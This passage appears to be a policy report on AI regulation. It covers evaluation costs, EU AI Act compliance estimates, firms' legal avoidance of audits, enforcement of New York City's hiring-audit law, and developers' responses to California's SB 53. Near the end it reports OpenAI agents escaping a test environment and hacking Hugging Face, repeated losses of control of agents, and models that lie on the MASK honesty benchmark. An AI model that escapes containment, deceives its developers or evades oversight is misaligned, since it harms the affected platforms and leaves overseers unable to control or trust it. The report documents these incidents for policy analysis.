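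*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on the same kind of programming problem, depending on the model and the software around it. The total cost also rises with the number of tasks, the number of steps in each and the number of times the tester repeats them, but before release it does not depend on the number of users.

Agent tests need repeating because results vary from run to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a test on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. Testers can shorten simple question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold and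 still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best savings for agent benchmarks are only about two- to threefold.

A small developer would pay much less because it has only its own product to test. Running the 500 programming problems eight times, at $760 per run, costs about $6,000. For a firm with a simple product, computing is likely to be one of the smallest expenses.

However, these benchmarks mostly measure skill, and the invoices don't include the cost of people's work. A small developer that had to run a trial like Anthropic's on biological weapons would spend most of its money on participants and experts. *Required Evaluations* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes the AI company Hugging Face on what makes evaluations expensive. Three of the five items it lists are kinds of expertise (technical, legal and social), and the other two are computing power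 and the creation and labelling of data.

Shi and colleagues point out that a team tunes its agent and retests it after each change, often dozens of times in one development cycle. Thirty runs at $760 each would cost almost $23,000. The law can also require repeated work. California's reporting duty, which few small firms face, applies again to every substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year. The EU Act also requires updates to the documentation and the conformity assessment after substantial changes, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How much will the Artificial Intelligence Act cost Europe?* (2021). A firm that builds on someone else's model may have to test again when its supplier updates the model.

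### The quality system and the €400,000 figure

Under the plans that Renda and colleagues priced, a firm could have an accredited body approve its quality management system instead of examining each product in full. Their figures for this option rely heavily on estimates from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. His estimates are for a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device in the EU. Six of the 11 workshop participants who gave written feedback considered them the most realistic. The table gives the costs for a company that starts without a quality management system.

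| Item | Cost | When the firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | Once |
| Training staff | €1,600 | Once; grows with the number of employees |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | Once |
| Setting up and auditing an information security system | €62,550 | Once |
| Documenting the quality system | €3,200 | Once |
| Documenting the product | €10,000–30,000 | For each product |
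| Outside review of the product's documentation | €3,000–7,500 | For each product |
| Yearly outside audit | €9,000 | Every year |
| One employee to oversee the system | €62,400 | Every year |

The one-off items cost between €193,000 and €330,050 in total. About nine-tenths of that is for things the firm needs to buy only once, so a second product would cost between €13,000 and €37,500.

The twelve-person hiring firm would probably pay less than Cobbaert's company. The Act lets providers of hiring software assess themselves, so the firm wouldn't need the outside audits and reviews, and its remaining one-off costs would be roughly €125,000 to €225,000. It would still need somebody to maintain the system every year.

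These numbers became controversial within months. The Center for Data Innovation, an advocacy think tank, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years and warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the research institute that had led the original study, objected to both claims in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

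CEPS was right that the Center's €31 billion estimate was too high. By CEPS's reconstruction, the Center applied the study's 17% overhead (€29,277 on a €170,000 system) to all investment in AI. But the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total. Counting only those systems would cut the estimate to about €3 billion, and accounting for the required work that some firms already do would lower it further.

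The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. CEPS supposed that the Center reached it by adding the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to one year's maintenance of €71,400. For a company with no existing system, that is a reasonable upper bound for the first year, at least on the study's own assumptions. But it is misleading as the price of a typical product. A firm that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 up front.

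An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 claim was false because the Center had confused the Commission's impact assessment with the study behind it. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, agree that the two are separate sources and that the Commission left some costs out of its assessment. One was the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought counting it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

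That may be true of most companies, but Renda and colleagues expected small ones to be less likely to have such a system. The Commission therefore left out the cost that would hit the least prepared developers hardest. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still gives the disputed figures of €400,000 and 17% as upper estimates.

### Newer estimates and American ones

A newer estimate comes from Standard Intelligence, a vendor with an interest in the subject. Its *Total cost estimates* puts the first-year cost at about €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system and €2.88 million for a large one with 25, or about €115,000 per system. Staff account for more than half of the cost. But its *Compliance costs* defines a small organisation as one with 50 to 200 employees, so this estimate, like Cobbaert's, describes a company several times larger than the hiring firm.

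American estimates are harder to use because they cover different duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told NTIA that an AI audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another commenter called audit costs modest relative to development costs. The Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw has since claimed that small businesses in California will pay nearly $16,000 a year under the state's combined privacy, cybersecurity and AI rules. That figure covers businesses that merely use AI, and it doesn't separate out the cost of testing.

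In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, Rinehart (2025) suspected that official compliance estimates for California's privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting duty were too low. He asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed, and their answers were consistently higher. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no payroll records to work from. None of these estimates covers the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

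### The same bill for two firms

The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the EU study's total for the whole economy can't show whether small firms carry a disproportionate share. As a simple example of how the burden could vary with firm size, assume that a mandate costs any firm $200,000 to set up and $70,000 a year to maintain, and that firms earn a 10% profit.

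| | Firm with $2 million in revenue | Firm with $2 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First year's cost as a share of revenue | 13.5% | 0.0135% |
| Later years' cost as a share of revenue | 3.5% | 0.0035% |
| Profit before the mandate | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Profit in the first year | Loss of $70,000 | $199.73 million |

In practice the two firms wouldn't pay the same amount. But even if the small firm paid half the cost and the large one paid ten times as much, the small firm would still spend 50 times as large a share of its revenue.

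Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament who criticised the Commission's figures, did a similar calculation for a firm with €10 million in turnover and the same 10% margin. He concluded that the cost would reduce the firm's profit by 40%, with the entire set-up charged to a single year. After that, the €71,400 in maintenance would take about 7% of the profit.

The loss from delay, by contrast, grows with sales. If a new product should bring in half of each firm's revenue, a three-month delay costs the small firm $250,000 in sales and the large firm $250 million, the same share of revenue. The small firm's loss is about as large as its first-year compliance bill. The large firm can probably borrow to cover the gap, while the small one may run out of cash.

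### What firms report lacking

There is little evidence on how ready small firms are, despite the debate about cost. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, surveyed 15 professionals about the EU Act and interviewed ten experts, most of them in Germany. They recruited survey respondents through social media, mailing lists and direct contacts, and people already interested in the Act were more likely to answer. Five of the 15 respondents worked for small or medium-sized organisations (fewer than 250 employees). The answers help identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is.

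Lack of knowledge was one obstacle. About a third of the respondents rated their knowledge of the Act as low, although nearly all considered it important. Respondents were also unsure how to interpret the Act's provisions in a particular project. Only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements.

Nine of the 15 also named cost and effort as a barrier to obtaining the data they needed. One said the main challenge was finding the capacity for this work while meeting daily deadlines. Almost half spent less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking their regulatory duties, which suggests that many of them had yet to face the big expenses.

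Respondents also widely agreed that they lacked standard metrics and reference data with known correct answers. Lai and colleagues cite separate interviews with 23 organisations, in which tight deadlines, high costs and uneven access to the committees that write the standards emerged as obstacles, particularly for start-ups and smaller firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) describes the original deadline of August 2026 as unrealistic for many businesses because the official guidance and harmonised standards weren't finished.

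### If the test were free

If a public body gave the hiring firm a free bias test and the computing power to run it, the cost of trying in the earlier model would fall, but the chance of success might not rise much.

To check whether its software treats older applicants unfairly, the firm would still need realistic applications with the right labels, and its customers may not have permission to share theirs. It would also need someone who can tell whether a difference between two groups reflects a flaw in the software or chance in a small sample. The firm lacks this skill partly because it lacks money. With enough money, it could hire that person and pay for better data.

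Small developers also face problems that are harder to solve with money. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points out that a start-up using another company's model may have little access to information about how that company built and tested it. A large customer might obtain the information by contract, but a twelve-person firm has little bargaining power. Some evaluations also lack an agreed pass mark. One commenter told NTIA that mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias in AI "do not yet exist", and used this to argue against compulsory audits in employment.

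Cost is therefore a serious obstacle for small developers, but it is the deciding one only where an established test exists and the firm can get the information needed to run it. Even if the test is free, someone at the firm has to work out the cause of any problem it finds, such as software ranking older applicants lower, and fix it.

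## How do firms avoid an AI audit requirement, and how often?

A firm that can't afford a required evaluation, or doesn't want one, can look for a reading of the law that exempts it. Researchers have identified several such readings of the EU AI Act, but it is much harder to count the firms that rely on them. The best evidence on how often firms avoid an audit requirement comes from New York City, where academics and state auditors have both examined what happened under the city's law on hiring software.

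### Three ways around the EU Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. The conduct must obey the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and save the firm money. The authors sort avoision into three levels by how much of the Act the firm escapes.

A firm can avoid all of the Act's requirements by staying outside its scope. The Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy. The twelve-person hiring firm could require a recruiter to approve each ranking, then argue that its software has no autonomy because it only advises a human. The authors call this adding a human veneer. The recruiter's approval might do little for applicants, because people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI. The legal argument also looks weak, since the Act's definition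 includes systems that produce recommendations.

At the next level, the firm accepts that the Act covers its kind of product but claims an exemption. The Act exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research, so a company might label a model as research while profiting from it in other ways. The paper's precedent is Japanese whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for science.

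A firm that can't escape the Act can still try to stay out of a stricter category. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The hiring firm could build its software to order for a large recruitment agency and let the agency sell it under the agency's brand. The agency would then be the provider, and those duties would fall on a company that hadn't written the software.

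The paper is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often firms do any of this. It describes the behaviour as hypothetical and little documented so far. The Act's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so there are no cases to count yet for those duties.

### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city enacted it in late 2021 and, after two delays, put it into effect in July 2023. An employer must have its hiring tool independently audited each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

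The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor finds the share of candidates the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look.

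Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.7, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, though not necessarily with others. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the audit results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define this as an employer relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

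Suppose two New York employers lease the same software. The first gives its score 40% of the weight in a decision and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't. An employer that counted the score and the interview equally would also be exempt, because the score wouldn't outweigh the interview. Nominal human review, which looks doubtful as a way to avoid the EU Act's requirements, therefore works well in New York as long as the human's judgement officially counts for at least as much as the software's score.

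### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

*Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, examined how many employers were visibly complying a few months after the law took effect. The initial list of 568 employers included companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers found in a pilot search. The researchers excluded businesses far from New York, which left 511, and randomly selected 391 of those.

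After an hour's training, 155 Cornell students did the search, acting as job seekers. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. They recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice, and the researchers discarded false leads. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, also emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

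| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

Some of the study's limits would make these figures too low. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also found the search frustrating and often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. The emails turned up two audits that the students had missed.

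The choice of sample probably raised the audit figure. The pilot search had already found audits from 14 employers, and the researchers deliberately included the employers from that search in their list. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them. Many of the 18 audits may therefore come from employers whose audits the researchers already knew about. A sample chosen without using the pilot search would probably have shown a rate below 5%.

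Employers that recruit at Cornell tend to offer professional jobs, so the rate of posting audits may differ for warehouses or restaurants. The figures also combine small and large employers, so they can't show whether small employers posted audits less often.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

Wright and colleagues call the 5% rate "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They therefore don't interpret the rate as mass disobedience. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The right-hand column below shows what each would mean legally.

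| Possible explanation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated hiring tool | The law doesn't apply |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | A breach, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Lawful avoidance if it is right, a breach if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | A breach for as long as it uses the tool |
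| It has an audit but has decided not to post it | A breach |
| It sends its notice to applicants by email or post | Compliance with the duty to give notice |
| It has posted the document somewhere hard to find | Uncertain, because the law requires a conspicuous posting |

To turn the count into a compliance rate, researchers would need to know how many employers used a tool that the law covers. Nobody outside the companies knows this, so the study's evidence is consistent with very different rates. Compliance with the posting duty could have been 100% if only 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used such a tool, but it would have been about half if a tenth did and around 13% if 40% did.

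The law gives outsiders no good way to tell whether an employer's tool is covered. Coverage depends on how much weight a manager gives the tool's score, which applicants never see. The law also has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that its tool is not covered.

The replies to Consumer Reports suggest how employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may use no automated tools, and others may have interpreted the definition in their own favor. Two of the remaining three supplied audits. The third said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is the closest example of exit in the study, although the company gave up a tool rather than one of its own products.

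One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the rule didn't cover its tool. Others posted statements that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. They could still need an audit, because the rule also covers tools that count for more than any other factor. Some employers may therefore have misunderstood the rule.

### Between employer, vendor and auditor

Most employers that use hiring software lease it from a vendor, which trains and maintains the model. Local Law 144 puts its duties on the employer rather than the vendor, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. As a result, according to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires usually has direct access to the vendor's model and training data.

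The city's rules ease the problem by letting employers that use the same model pool their data, provided that each contributes its own. Some employers apparently just posted the same report as their vendor. The 18 posted audits contained only 13 different reports. A vendor's report may reveal little about how the tool treats a particular employer's applicants, who could be much older, more specialised or more local than the average. An employer that posts such a report without contributing data achieves only formal compliance, because its own use of the tool hasn't been checked.

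The most direct evidence of evasion comes from auditors. In interviews for a companion study led by Lara Groves, several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The study of the 391 employers relays these accounts without giving the number of clients, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

An employer has a reason to hide a bad result, because a posted ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or a government agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that non-compliance with Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, assuming the top penalty of $1,500 every day. They argue that a discrimination case could cost far more, though their example, a 2023 federal settlement over age discrimination in automated hiring, was for only $365,000. But an employer that expects no inspection will weigh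 the risk of a lawsuit against an expected fine of almost nothing.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. But in December 2025, New York State wrote liability for disparate impact into its own human rights law, which may lead to more state claims, according to National Law Review. Employers in New York City therefore still have a reason to keep a bad audit private.

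Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. People in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate that rule, but the two findings can't be compared directly because one counts ratios and the other counts tools. Each of the 13 published reports contained about 30 ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough for a tool to violate the rule. The nine low ratios could all come from one report or from nine different ones.

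Selective posting is still a plausible explanation. The researchers know of one employer that took down an audit showing low ratios for two groups, but the employer didn't reply when asked about it and may have stopped using the tool in New York. The auditors' accounts of clients who withheld their results are stronger evidence of selective posting than the pattern in the numbers.

Even a posted audit can leave out the people most at risk. The city's rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Employers left out a fifth of all ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

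### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits and so benefits when employers are worried, but DLA Piper's account gives the same figures.

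One company could account for several of the 17 findings, so they don't give a failure rate of 17 in 32. They are also only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them all fully. The comparison is more useful for judging the regulator, which looked at the same companies and missed nearly everything the Comptroller's staff considered a possible problem. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise.

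All 32 companies came from lists, compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit. Posting an audit therefore exposed a company to the review, which couldn't catch employers that had posted nothing. Those employers had little to fear unless somebody complained.

Filing a complaint was hard. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. The hotline didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and it told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department's website had no clear instructions for filing a complaint. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024, but given these obstacles, the lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers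 were complying.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It was unlikely to find such evidence where it had looked. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it has this power but rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the weak enforcement was at least partly a choice.

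The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The refusals matter more for null compliance than the agreed changes do, because applicants seldom know enough to report an employer that has posted nothing.

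### A stronger agency in 2026

The department has changed considerably since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million.

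In the same month, the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. That case shows the department can take on a large company, but it had evidence, and underpaid workers have good reason to complain. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that a tool scored the application, let alone how much the score counted.

On 1 October the department and two other city agencies issued a policy statement on AI. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), the agencies warned that a company can't avoid responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. This warning doesn't address the main way around Local Law 144, in which an employer claims the law doesn't cover its tool because the tool has too little influence.

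The new data scientists could help if the department used them to look for employers that had posted nothing, for instance by asking vendors for customer lists or employers for their scoring rules. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. But as long as coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, an investigator would have to examine individual hiring decisions to prove a breach.

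### From hiring tools to model releases

New York's experience applies only partly to testing AI models before release. The duty there falls on employers that use a tool, and most of them didn't build it. A developer that must test its own model has the access that New York's auditors lacked. A small firm that builds on another company's model is more like the New York employers, because it is responsible for a system it can't fully inspect.

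A missing document is also easier to interpret when the law covers public releases, because anyone can see that a company has launched a new model. The frontier laws of California and New York State define their scope mainly by computing power and revenue, which don't depend on how a customer describes its decisions. Outsiders may not know the exact figures, but they can often tell that a leading company's newest model is covered. A model used only internally is much harder to detect, so null compliance could easily arise there.

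Wright and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hiring: audit any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much the employer says it relies on the result, and post all audits in one public repository. An employer could then no longer avoid the requirement by changing how much weight it gives the result, but it could still hide that it used a tool at all.

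Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's trial on biological weapons, also leave far more to the tester's judgment than bias audits do, since a bias audit applies a fixed formula to records of who was selected. A developer therefore has more room to produce a reassuring result without breaking any rule. New York's figures don't measure how often developers would do this.

The motive for hiding a bad result applies more easily to frontier AI developers. Like New York City's law, the American frontier AI laws require disclosure without setting a score that a system must reach. A developer whose test finds a serious danger creates evidence that could be used against it in court, and so does an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6. Either may decide that a thorough test is riskier than a superficial one.

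The closest match is probably the EU's planned regime for high-risk systems, which will also cover hiring software. The duty will fall mainly on the vendor, who has access to the model. But the vendor will usually do its own assessment and make the first judgement about whether its product is high-risk. If regulators don't check those judgements, they could hear as little from firms as in New York and be just as unable to tell why.

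Local Law 144 offers almost no evidence on whether public support would help. The Comptroller found that the city had done very little to inform employers or the public about the law. Some employers may have failed to comply because they had never heard of it or couldn't find an auditor, and advice might have helped them. Advice would have been much less useful to employers that had a finished audit and chose not to post it.

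## How have the largest developers responded to the first binding rules?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic employ their own testers and lawyers, so they can't blame ignorance of the law or a shortage of auditors, as some New York employers could. When one of them publishes a report late or departs from its own safety plan, the cause can't be a lack of capacity. Their conduct is therefore some evidence of how much non-compliance would remain if public support gave small developers everything they now lack.

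The record of developers' responses is short because California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until August.

### Frameworks written for the law

Many large developers already had a safety framework when California began requiring them to publish one and follow it. At or after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies had promised to publish one. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

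The law still prompted new documents. xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared in the text that it complied with the act. xAI (2026) released a revised version in June. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

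All five companies would pass if compliance were judged by counting documents, but Anthropic's case shows how little can be learned from such a count. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would add specified safeguards, or pause, if a model reached a given capability. For SB 53 it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central one, the commitment to pause.

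Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their promises, but the incentive she describes is plausible. A law that turns a company's promises into duties gives the company a reason to promise less. The result resembles the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues described. It is not evasion or avoidance, since Anthropic is covered by the law and may well be obeying it.

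The retreat on pausing probably came from competition rather than from SB 53, California's disclosure law. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding such a capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The Future of Life Institute's index also records weakened or cancelled pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, some of them tied to what competitors do.

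### The reports that accompany a release

xAI offers the clearest comparison of release reports before and after SB 53. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details.

xAI has published cards for its 2026 models, although their timing is in dispute. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, wrote that Grok 4.5 launched on 9 July without one. (xAI now trades as SpaceXAI.) A card for Grok 4.5 does exist, but it is unclear when it appeared. The same trade news site, in Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence*, said that the next model also arrived without a card. Yet xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) bears the launch date, 12 August. Either the site missed the card or xAI posted it after the date printed on it. A regulator could settle the question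 from server records, while a reader can't.

xAI writes that the main purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful. That is closer to a product guide than to a risk assessment. Five days after launching Grok 4.6, xAI revised that model's card to correct the results of four tests, including one on self-harm and MASK, which measures how often a model lies. Anyone who used the card to judge the model on launch day was relying on wrong figures for those tests.

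### When the developer interprets its own promise

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

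OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in substitute tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

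If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke a duty that applied to it, but if OpenAI is right, it followed a badly drafted plan. Nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding which reading was correct before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A dispute over Google in the same month concerned what counts as a new model. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February it shipped a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update,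 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced model for seven days, a reasonable but unproven suspicion.

An older case at xAI was much easier to judge. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. That could reflect real improvement, or xAI may have stopped working on the problem once the model passed.

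xAI looks worst of the three partly because it had published a number. An outsider could compare 71.9 with 50 in a moment, whereas the argument over OpenAI's wording has no agreed answer. If regulators punish only the lapses they can prove, a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to keep numbers out of its framework.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Critics soon told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the company's framework requires safeguards before development can continue, so this was a second allegation that OpenAI had departed from its own plan.

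California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and then served the company with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. His two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, but California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which might include breaches of other statutes.

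The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, but no court has ruled in the case. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, more than it had disclosed publicly. That figure counts incidents OpenAI reported to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Bonta's office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company says it has engaged constructively.

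The suit seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could matter far more than the fine.

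As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet paid a penalty under SB 53 itself. Bonta may have chosen the older laws because proving a breach of SB 53 would mean proving what an ambiguous framework required. The attack also happened during testing, so a report due at release would have come too late to prevent it. SB 53 does have a duty that can apply before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment, by default every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how well developers have met this duty.

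*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, gives the most thorough account of how SB 53 is meant to work. The law relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies are supposed to check the claims. The aim is partly to gather evidence for later laws. Ten months after SB 53 took effect, the report still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how the state should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI.

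The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year has largely matched that prediction. A watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, and the lawsuit followed a widely reported hack.

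### What Europe's Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act gives little detail on how developers should carry out the evaluations it requires of the most powerful models, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance in another way.

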